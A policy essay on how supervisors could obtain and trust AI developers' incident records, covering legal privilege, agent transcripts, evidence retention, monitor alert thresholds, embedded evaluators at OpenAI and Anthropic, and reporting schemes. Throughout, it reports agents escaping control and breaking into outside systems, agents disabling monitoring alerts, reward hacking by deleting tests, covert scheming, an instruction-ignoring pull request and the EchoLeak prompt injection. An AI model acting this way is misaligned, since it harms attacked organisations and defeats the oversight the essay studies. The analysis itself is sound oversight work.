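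The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The incidents weren't necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. But if the figures are right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did.

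California apparently got few details from its subpoenas to OpenAI. Its complaint says the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The complaint's introduction doesn't mention privilege as the reason. Privilege alone wouldn't justify withholding transcripts and network logs, though OpenAI could have other objections, such as trade secrets or the breadth of the demands. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

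Public accounts of OpenAI's 2026 incident reviews don't say that lawyers directed any of them. This is weak evidence that none were lawyer-led, because a company has little reason to mention the arrangement until someone demands the documents. OpenAI has said that it worked with the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers. Schwarcz and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's own figure that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020, so a lawyer-led review would not be unusual.

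Lawyers can also influence a review without directing it. Four people told Reuters that attempts to widen the internal review of the German wiki episode had met resistance, including from legal advisers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that OpenAI called claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation "false". If the sources are right, the most important effect of legal advice was on how far staff looked, and no privilege rule would give a supervisor findings from inquiries that staff never made.

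Under the Capital One test, OpenAI would easily show that it expected lawsuits after July, but it would have more trouble showing that it wouldn't have written the same report without that expectation. Its published incident plan already directs staff to establish the root cause, scope and impact of an event, much as Capital One's standing contract required Mandiant to investigate breaches. The October federal guidance also calls for root-cause analyses and after-action reports from developers, as Hoefer notes. A developer that adopts such practices makes these documents part of its ordinary business, and so easier for a supervisor or plaintiff to obtain. Some lawyers may therefore advise against promising too much in a written procedure.

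The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* doesn't mention lawyers directing METR's investigation. If they didn't direct it, OpenAI would struggle to claim privilege over METR's longer private report. That could make developers less willing to let outsiders write down everything they find.

Anthropic also has to consider investors. According to Hoefer's article, the company filed registration papers with US securities regulators in October for a planned public sale of shares. Investors can sue if a registration document misstates or omits important facts. If a company warned that its models might someday act without permission when it knew they already had, its incident log would help investors show that the warning was misleading.

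Privilege doesn't excuse a company from disclosing facts that securities law requires it to disclose. It can protect the lawyers' advice about whether an incident was important enough to disclose, but not the date staff discovered it. Preparing to sell shares could improve a developer's records, because executives need reliable information before they sign the offering documents. It could also make staff more cautious about how they describe incidents.

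A supervisor can avoid many disputes over privilege by requiring developers to produce the records it needs. Some lawyers in the interview study allowed a final report to satisfy a client's regulators, and one prepared a separate report when data protection or health privacy rules required documentation. A rule requiring a factual report on every serious incident would make that report a routine business record, so a company couldn't plausibly claim it existed only because of a lawsuit. If the developer still withheld documents, the supervisor should ask for a list of them with each one's date, author, recipients and claimed privilege. If the list showed that the lawyers had a 60-page technical analysis and the engineers had only one page, the inspector would know that the real review had taken place under the lawyers.

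## How AI development records differ from those of banks and airlines

Lawyers can influence how engineers write up an incident, but engineers write only a small part of an AI developer's records. The rest includes transcripts of what agents did, reasoning that the model wrote out, saved copies of the model, and the code that trained it. Banks and airlines keep automatic records too, but an AI developer can also put a saved copy of a model back in the same situation to see whether it repeats a mistake, which a bank can't do with a clerk who sent a payment twice.

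### What each record can prove

An agent's transcript contains its inputs, its outputs and whatever its tools returned, so it can establish that the agent sent a particular command. But it covers only what passed through the agent. For example, the transcript of an agent that operates a web browser may not show whether the agent or its user accepted a site's data policy in an earlier session (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

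Investigators also need the agent's instructions to tell whether an action was "uninstructed", as the federal definition of a control incident requires. These include the user's request and the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the users' questions alone couldn't have explained those answers. The federal definition covers implicit as well as explicit limits, so the lack of a written prohibition doesn't prove that the operator allowed an action.

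Investigators can test the version of the model involved in an incident if it was saved. If staff saved several versions during training, investigators can compare them to find roughly when a behaviour appeared. A newer version sold under the same name may behave differently, and so may the original version without its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools.

Training environments are the tasks and simulated computers on which a model practises, and reward code scores its attempts. If the code awards points whenever a program passes its tests, a model that deletes the failing tests scores as well as one that fixes the program. An inspector could tell from the code that the developer rewarded cheating, but not that this reward caused a particular incident months later. Causes can also be hard to find in a list of changes. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively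 flattering, and OpenAI suspected the cause was several changes that "had looked beneficial individually", so an inspector who reviewed them one at a time would probably have approved them all.

Evaluation settings record the tools, network access and safeguards that staff intended a model to have during a test. The actual conditions may differ, as in Anthropic's supposedly offline hacking tests. Even a correctly configured test can mislead. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut its o3 model's rate of covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, from 13% to 0.4% in tests. OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted the results.

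### Explaining a single event

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups, and one incident can involve all three. They borrow from methods that aviation investigators use for human error. System factors, such as training and scaffolding, are the same wherever the agent works. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular case. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

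IT Brief New Zealand describes a harmless case involving the long-task model whose internal rollout OpenAI paused. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model quickly, and found a way to improve the results. OpenAI had told it to report them only in Slack, a workplace messaging app, but it followed the challenge's public instructions and opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code.

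The transcript would establish what the model did but might not explain why. The explanations in this table are hypothetical.

| Possible explanation | Kind of cause | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| The two sets of instructions conflicted and neither had clear priority | Contextual | System prompt, OpenAI's request, the challenge's instructions |
| The model had permission to post publicly although the task didn't require it | Contextual | List of tools, login details and network permissions |
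| The scaffolding dropped the Slack instruction during a long task | System | Log of the exact text the model received at each step |
| Training had rewarded following a project's own instructions | System | Reward code and training environments |
| The model overlooked the Slack instruction | Cognitive | Written reasoning, and reruns with the instruction repeated |
| The model noticed the instruction but gave priority to the challenge's rules | Cognitive | Written reasoning, and reruns with a clear order of priority |

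Each explanation needs a different fix. If the scaffolding dropped the instruction, rewording it wouldn't help. If training was the cause, blocking public posts would prevent another pull request, but the model might still ignore its operator's limits elsewhere. An engineer who read only the transcript could easily blame the conflicting instructions, rewrite them and close the incident.

Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report identify the exact model and its tools and include the relevant parts of the logs, with sensitive details removed. The developer would keep the complete logs, the history of changes to the system and the state of each tool before, during and after the event, in case an investigator asks for them. No one would require all these records for a minor incident such as one stray pull request.

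### Where fear could still affect the records

An agent's transcript can be stored automatically, even if staff are afraid of inspectors. That fear is more likely to affect what the company monitors, which events it flags, and how long it keeps records of the rest.

People review very few agent runs. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports OpenAI's figures for the monitor on its internal coding agents. In five months the monitor analysed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts for people to review, many of them from deliberate tests. If it analysed 20 million runs, it raised about one such alert for every 20,000. A slightly higher alert threshold might halve the number of alerts without anyone falsifying or deleting a record. A manager who feared inspectors could also exempt some projects from monitoring, or delete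 transcripts sooner and cite storage costs, which might be a valid reason.

Choices about alert rules are easier to check than an engineer's failure to report a problem, because they usually leave traces in the monitoring settings. A supervisor could ask for a dated history of changes to the rules, with the name of whoever approved each one. It could also ask the developer to apply last year's rules to this year's transcripts. If the old rules produced 2,000 alerts and the new ones 1,000, the difference would be due to the rules. An airline can't recheck a cockpit conversation that no pilot reported and no equipment kept.

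This works only for events that leave a machine-made record, so candour still matters for the human decisions around an incident.

### Counting an event with hundreds of agents

Aviation regulators have an obvious unit for counting because each flight has one aircraft and one crew, but AI developers have no equivalent. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Under the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA, a control incident can involve "one or more" agents, so all 700 can belong to one incident, but the definition doesn't specify where one occurrence ends and the next begins.

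If OpenAI followed the banks' rule of one event per root cause, it might record everything from the agents' first notes on its internal server in May to the July break-in as a single entry. That would avoid inflating the total, but it could hide the fact that agents got out again two days after OpenAI rebuilt the server.

Smaller cases are ambiguous too. The 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted in May and August could be counted as one incident, two or 20. Differences in counting may also partly explain why the TechRadar article's own tally is much higher than the number of disclosed accounts it reports.

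Counting agents can also overstate the evidence. If 700 pilots independently made the same mistake, that would be strong evidence of a widespread problem, but 700 copies of a few models, reading the same messages, could be repeating a single error. Dividing by the number of runs doesn't fully solve this, because one run may last minutes and another several days.

A supervisor could ask for one entry per event that lists the agents, runs and outside organisations involved, the number of unauthorised actions, and the first and last dates. Linking entries with related causes would show where earlier fixes had failed. The supervisor could use the number of organisations to judge how far the harm had spread and the number of separate causes to judge the firm's controls.

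### Replaying and rerunning an event

Investigators can replay the actions an agent took or run the model again to see what it does. A replay feeds the recorded actions to a new monitor or blocking rule to test whether it would have caught them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October federal practices suggest this test before a developer restarts its agents. But passing the test shows only that the new control catches the recorded sequence of actions, and an agent may find a different sequence that the control misses.

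Investigators can run the model again to help identify a cause. Suppose they repeat the NanoGPT task 100 times with both sets of instructions and 100 times without the challenge's own instructions. If the model opens a pull request in 40 of the first 100 runs and two of the second 100, the conflicting instructions probably contributed.

To approximate the original conditions, investigators need the exact model version, scaffolding, temperature (which controls how much outputs vary) and random seeds (the starting numbers for random choices). Even then, the outside world may have changed. For example, a website may have new text, or an agent on a message board may read a different message first and act differently.

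Reproducing rare behaviour can take an impractical number of reruns. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, investigators need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the incident was an attack on a real company, they can't let the agent repeat it, so they have to build a copy of the victim's systems, which the model may recognise as fake. Failing to reproduce an incident therefore doesn't show that the model wasn't at fault, although reproducing it is good evidence about the cause.

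### When the model writes the evidence

A model's written reasoning can be the most direct evidence of what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But they also cite research showing that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove the model's actions. OpenAI acknowledged that its results on scheming relied on being able to read and trust models' written reasoning.

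An inspector should therefore give more weight to what the reasoning contains than to what it omits. If the model in the NanoGPT case wrote that OpenAI wanted the results only in Slack, it had clearly processed the instruction. If it never mentioned Slack, it might have overlooked the instruction or taken it into account without writing that down. The inspector should also check whether the reasoning ever affected the model's score during training, as it did with some GPT-5 models, since that can teach a model to hide its plans.

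Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that existing frameworks for responding to computer incidents don't adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. A bank clerk's motives can be just as hard to establish, but the clerk's explanation is usually separate evidence from the bank's ledger. An AI agent's reasoning and actions may be recorded in the same transcript, on a computer the agent can use.

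An AI agent may be able to change the evidence in a developer's records, or keep some of it from being created. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

### Keeping evidence and protecting it from changes

The October federal practices call for time-stamped logs that resist tampering and that agents can't reach. A developer can do this by immediately copying each entry to separate storage that accepts new entries but blocks edits to old ones. This also keeps employees from altering the log. Accurate times would have helped METR, which had to reconstruct when OpenAI's agents acted.

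The systems an agent acts on keep their own logs, and TechRadar recommends using these because the agent doesn't write them. These logs are good evidence, but if an attacker manipulates a trusted agent, they may show an ordinary action by an authorised account, according to government guidance described by TechInformed. Investigators would then need both the system's log and the agent's transcript to see who had directed the action.

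The federal practices also recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. METR's analysis would not have met the cross-checking recommendation, because it relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack.

Developers are supposed to preserve whatever model weights, checkpoints (versions saved during training) and logs an investigation needs. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds the training, evaluation and deployment environments to the list. But nobody knows what an investigation will need until someone notices the incident, and the developer may have deleted the evidence by then. The same agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, which limits what an agent can leave behind for later. A developer that follows both recommendations has to copy the evidence elsewhere before wiping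 a machine.

Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes a federal baseline under which government agencies' logs should stay searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Under that rule, evidence of Anthropic's January break-in would still have existed in August, though it might no longer have been searchable.

AI developers often keep customers' conversations for less time than banks and airlines keep their records. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers the option of having nothing stored by default. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. If a customer's agent had sent it, a developer with a 30-day limit would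 have deleted the transcript before anyone looked.

Keeping everything would be expensive. A model with a trillion numerical parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. Saving a copy, called a checkpoint, every hour for 30 days would take about 1,440 terabytes. A developer could reasonably keep every transcript from its tests for a year but only a few checkpoints from each training run. Ezell and colleagues would extend the retention period for customers' agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases or financial decisions.

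To save space, a developer might keep summaries and discard the transcripts. The guidance for government agencies warns that summaries may be useless once an analyst starts to investigate, and it treats AI outputs as derived data, not the authoritative record. An inspector can use an AI's summary to decide where to look but still needs the transcript.

The US has no settled standard for this evidence. On 2 November 2026 NIST published Internal Report 8621, a summary of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. NIST (2026), a collection of the workshop speakers' abstracts, includes a recommendation to set up prompt logs and baselines of normal model behaviour before an incident. MeriTalk reports that NIST may extend its log-management guidance to cover model life-cycle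 events and forensic evidence, but hasn't set a deadline.

Another company may also hold some of the evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence, because cloud companies and other vendors may hold the technical records. Anthropic's break-ins happened in test environments built by Irregular, so a supervisor with access only to Anthropic's files might have missed Irregular's side of the misunderstanding about internet access.

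### Privacy, trade secrets and dangerous content

Customers tell AI systems about their health, money and work, and an agent may also read their email. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigations and protecting the sensitive information in them. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the federal practices with their privacy duties before an incident.

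Removing private details from an incident record can also remove the evidence needed to identify the cause. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential information. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public accounts that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the model's reasoning and the intermediate prompts, some of which could contain the user's confidential information.

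The privacy objection is weaker for records of tests and training runs, which often involve no customer. Most of the incidents disclosed in 2026 took place in these settings. The records can still contain a victim's secrets, such as login details that an agent copied during a break-in.

Reward code and scaffolding are valuable trade secrets, and model weights even more so, so a supervisor that took copies would become a target for thieves. Some transcripts are also dangerous in themselves, because a record of a successful break-in may show others how to repeat it, and transcripts of biology tests may contain hazardous answers.

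These are good reasons to have inspectors read the most sensitive records at the developer's premises and run tests on its machines. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site access to models for similar reasons. But working on site makes inspectors more dependent on the developer's search tools and technical help. If only a few officials have access, they may also lack the expertise to interpret the evidence. To offset some of the secrecy, Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing parts of the incident data or having investigators report regularly on trends.

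### How far the comparison with flight data holds

Like AI developers, airlines keep automatic records, since their flight-data programmes record events whether or not the crew reports them. Fear of the consequences can affect the records in similar ways in both industries, because the company still decides how much to keep and how closely to examine it.

AI development records are harder to interpret than flight data. An analyst can compare an aircraft's recorded altitude with its assigned altitude, but an AI agent's transcript is mostly text and code, and the important line may be one that nobody thought to search for. Unlike an aircraft, an agent also writes part of its own record and may be able to alter the rest. A supervisor of AI developers therefore has to check that the recording system is reliable before using its data to judge whether staff are reporting candidly.

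## On what terms outsiders have been admitted to AI developers

No government inspector appears to have worked inside a frontier AI developer yet. The closest equivalent is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works at the company with some access to its staff and systems. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". Both companies signed the White House accord later that month. The accord lists independent evaluation among its safety measures but, as Reuters points out, does not specify how the reviews should work.

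### Anthropic and Faculty

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic says evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This access is broader than any OpenAI has agreed to so far, but in October Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could read and how it would report its findings.

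Employee-like access should include the incident log if an ordinary Anthropic engineer can search it. But Faculty would need this in writing, because a company can restrict a log to a few teams and still truthfully say that an evaluator sees what most employees see.

Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly, and it has a much larger commercial relationship with Faculty's parent, Accenture. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, and Accenture does. Faculty may still do honest work, but a damaging report would hurt a product that its parent helps clients use. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding,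 which would avoid this problem.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce study how models behave, while Goodfire studies their internal workings. Each agreement has its own terms. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, on thezvi, and on two news reports, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

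| Assessor | Question | Records and systems | Staff it may interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert the controls on them, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, training code and data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviours, records of interventions in training | Those OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and misalignment monitoring records from that run | Unclear |
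| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating? | A handful of models, some internal tests, many past transcripts, safety documents | Those OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear |

The published terms don't appear to give outsiders access to the log of incidents that staff report. Apollo's flagged behaviours and METR's monitoring records come closest, and both are probably mostly generated automatically. An assessor admitted on Apollo's terms in June 2026 might have seen OpenAI's agents using an internal server as a message board. It probably wouldn't have seen the more important failure, which was that on-call staff knew about the board and let the evaluation continue.

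Apollo Research had asked for broader access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as how it responds to concerning behaviour, as on its models. An outsider would look for that response in an incident log. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers a truly independent assessment to require an employee's level of access, including all relevant data, logs and documents, even those a developer might want to hide.

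Apollo had six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's assessment was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, according to Mother Jones (whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright).

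Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its six-week pilot, which starts in early December. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A supervisor should copy this arrangement, because a list of refusals from several developers would show officials which records developers will resist handing over.

The funding differs too. OpenAI does not pay Transluce and covers only its computing costs, equipment and office space. Goodfire seems the least independent of the four, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's research is no less useful to OpenAI for this, but it is a different service from inspection.

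### Talking to staff

In a report by the US radio network NPR, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that assessors can talk freely only with staff on an approved list and can't read internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and ask the company for a statement about things they learned informally.

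The reply answers part of the criticism, since a researcher who already knows whom she needs to talk to can ask for that person. But an engineer with a worry nobody has thought to ask about has to let her employer know before she can discuss it properly, and she is the person an inspector would most want to hear from. The lack of Slack access matters for a similar reason, because staff often message colleagues about a problem before anyone writes a report, if anyone ever does.

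Apollo needs such a statement from OpenAI before it can publish what it learned only from employees, though it can report when OpenAI has declined to give one. This gives engineers some protection, since a stray remark won't be published without OpenAI's statement. But to get the statement, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and because the list of approved staff is short, managers may be able to guess who said it.

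OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak's firing may have been unrelated to his contact with outsiders, but colleagues deciding how much to tell an assessor would almost certainly notice it.

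### Editorial control and trade secrets

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". On 5 October, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic's position with some evaluators had apparently softened by 8 October, Reuters reports.

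Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

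This is a real change for OpenAI. A year earlier, the contract terms in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Transluce has editorial control over its report and will give a complete version to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it still can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was used only internally, so Transluce couldn't have published results about it under these terms.

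The companies mainly argue that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Evaluators often work with several developers, and one who has read OpenAI's training code will still remember it when she evaluates Anthropic. One proposed safeguard would bar evaluators from being embedded at two developers at once. Another would have the developer's employees watch evaluators as they work. The first seems reasonable, but the second would undermine interviews, because an engineer is unlikely to admit in front of her employer's observer that she skipped a check.

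Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than what they read. Even limits on publication are hard to set, because the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones that show how risky a model is. This would be less of a problem for a supervisor than for Transluce or Apollo, whose value to the public depends on what they can publish. Bank examiners, for example, read far more than they could publish, and the law requires them to keep it confidential.

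### Why these programmes say little about inspectors

If OpenAI's staff turn out to be candid with Apollo, that won't show they would be candid with an inspector. Apollo can embarrass OpenAI but can't fine it or stop a training run. OpenAI also picked the assessors, agreed the questions and selected the staff, presumably choosing people who are comfortable talking to outsiders. Candid interviews with them would be poor evidence of how candid an engineer who has just made a mistake would be.

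A developer also has different incentives when it invites outsiders in voluntarily. It wants the arrangement to look successful, so its managers have reason to encourage cooperation for the few weeks or months it lasts. They would have other concerns if an inspector came every month for years and took notes that might support a penalty. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood had said much the same about their own work on the Hugging Face report.

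However, an engineer could prefer an inspector to Apollo if she fears seeing her mistake in the newspapers more than she fears a fine on her employer. Apollo will publish two reports, while a supervisor might keep everything it read confidential.

The larger problem is that nobody seems to be measuring how staff reports change when outsiders arrive. If engineers stopped filing reports the day Apollo arrived, Apollo couldn't tell without seeing the log.

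### Four proposals for reporting

Several researchers have proposed reporting systems that could give a supervisor more than these programmes do. The proposals differ mainly in how they try to keep reports candid.

GovAI's proposals would give the supervisor the most information. GovAI recommends mandatory reports of near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, and better ways to trace an agent to its developer. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face in July. Developers would also have to plan their repairs, and someone would check that they had made them. To keep reports candid, GovAI would pilot a safe harbour for firms that report early.

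The duty to preserve data helps a supervisor enforce a duty to report near misses. A supervisor can't punish a firm for leaving out an event that no outsider knows about, but if the transcripts still exist, it can sample them and look for near misses that the firm never reported. Sampling won't find a near miss that left no trace. A safe harbour for the firm also won't protect an engineer from her manager.

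*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society, and suggests some protection from liability to encourage them. This protection should make staff and their lawyers more candid if they mainly fear lawsuits, as many of the lawyers in the data-breach study did. It would help less if they mainly feared the supervisor. The serious objection is that someone harmed by an AI agent might lose the chance of compensation because the developer had filed a report. Legislators could address this by barring use of the report in court while still allowing lawsuits over the incident itself. A hospital whose systems an agent had entered, for example, could still sue and rely on the network logs. Broad immunity would be riskier, judging by the experience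 of the American states that gave it to polluters.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from citizens, such as journalists and members of the public. A citizen's report doesn't depend on the developer's candour, so fear inside the firm can't suppress it. But citizens can't see a test that nearly went wrong inside a company, which is a fair objection to relying on them for near misses, and those who can see an agent's behaviour may not know whose agent it is. They have a good record on events that reach the outside world. A volunteer moderator noticed the agents on the German wiki three months before OpenAI acknowledged them. Citizens' reports would also give the supervisor a second list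 to compare with the developer's.

Wei and Heim distinguish between systems that send reports to a regulator and those that send them to a body with no regulatory powers. Staff who fear penalties should report more candidly to a body without such powers, as pilots who didn't trust the FAA did to NASA. But the supervisor might then never learn about a dangerous failure at a particular firm. With so few frontier developers, removing names would do little to hide where a report came from.

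The best arrangement would use both kinds of recipient. Developers could send factual notices of serious incidents to the supervisor, and their staff could send accounts of mistakes and near misses to an independent body, which would pass on warnings of urgent hazards without naming anyone. The supervisor could still read the machine-made records but would lose the engineers' own explanations, so this arrangement makes sense only if letting the supervisor read those explanations would make staff much less candid.

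### A test with staggered access

A supervisor could find out by opening the staff reports of different teams to inspectors at different dates. Medical researchers use a similar design, called a stepped-wedge trial, when they want everyone to receive a treatment eventually but need a comparison in the meantime. At a developer with 24 teams it could work like this:

1. The supervisor draws lots to put the teams into four groups of six. For the first three months inspectors read no team's reports. They then gain access to one more group every three months.
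2. Throughout the test, the supervisor estimates every team's capture rate (the share of confirmed events that staff had reported) by the hospital auditors' method, with the same search software each time.
3. The experts who confirm the events don't know which teams' reports inspectors can read.

The supervisor would compare how the capture rate changes in newly opened teams with how it changes in teams that are still closed. The figures here are invented:

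| Teams | First three months | Next three months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened after three months | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Still closed | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

Reporting also fell in the closed teams, perhaps because everyone was busy with a product launch, so the estimated effect of access is a fall of 10 points rather than 15.

For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in capture rate between 60% in closed teams and 40% in open ones, the supervisor would need about 95 confirmed events from each group. If access lowered the rate only to 50%, it would need nearly 400 from each. It would need even more because events in the same team tend to resemble one another. Developers don't have that many break-ins, so the test would have to rely on minor events and near misses, probably from more than one company.

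Staff could also keep reporting events but describe them more vaguely. Reviewers who didn't know the dates could score each report on whether it named the failed control and the human decision behind the failure, then compare the report with the logs.

Engineers talk to each other and change teams, so fear could spread to teams whose reports inspectors can't read yet. The test would then understate the effect. Staff might also become cautious months early if they knew the timetable. The supervisor could reduce this by announcing each date only a week ahead. It would still have to tell staff that inspectors will have access, because the access can't affect them until they know about it.

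The inspectors would need real powers during the test, because if the supervisor promised not to penalise anyone until it was over, it would learn only how staff react to having their records read. It could learn more by restricting how the records of half the teams could be used, and leaving the other half without this protection. If reporting held up only in the protected teams, fear of penalties would be the likely cause of the drop in the others, and the supervisor would know which protection to offer. Dividing the teams again in this way would require still more events.

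Access would probably first discourage engineers from voicing doubts, and even a well-run test couldn't count the doubts they kept to themselves. Anonymous staff surveys before and after each opening date might give a rough idea of how many there were.

No US supervisor could impose this test today, but the embedded assessors could prepare for it. METR is already looking for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed in one large training run. If OpenAI also let METR check which of those failures staff had reported, the share reported would be a capture rate from before any inspector arrived. Researchers could calculate that rate later only if OpenAI had kept the transcripts and a dated copy of the log.
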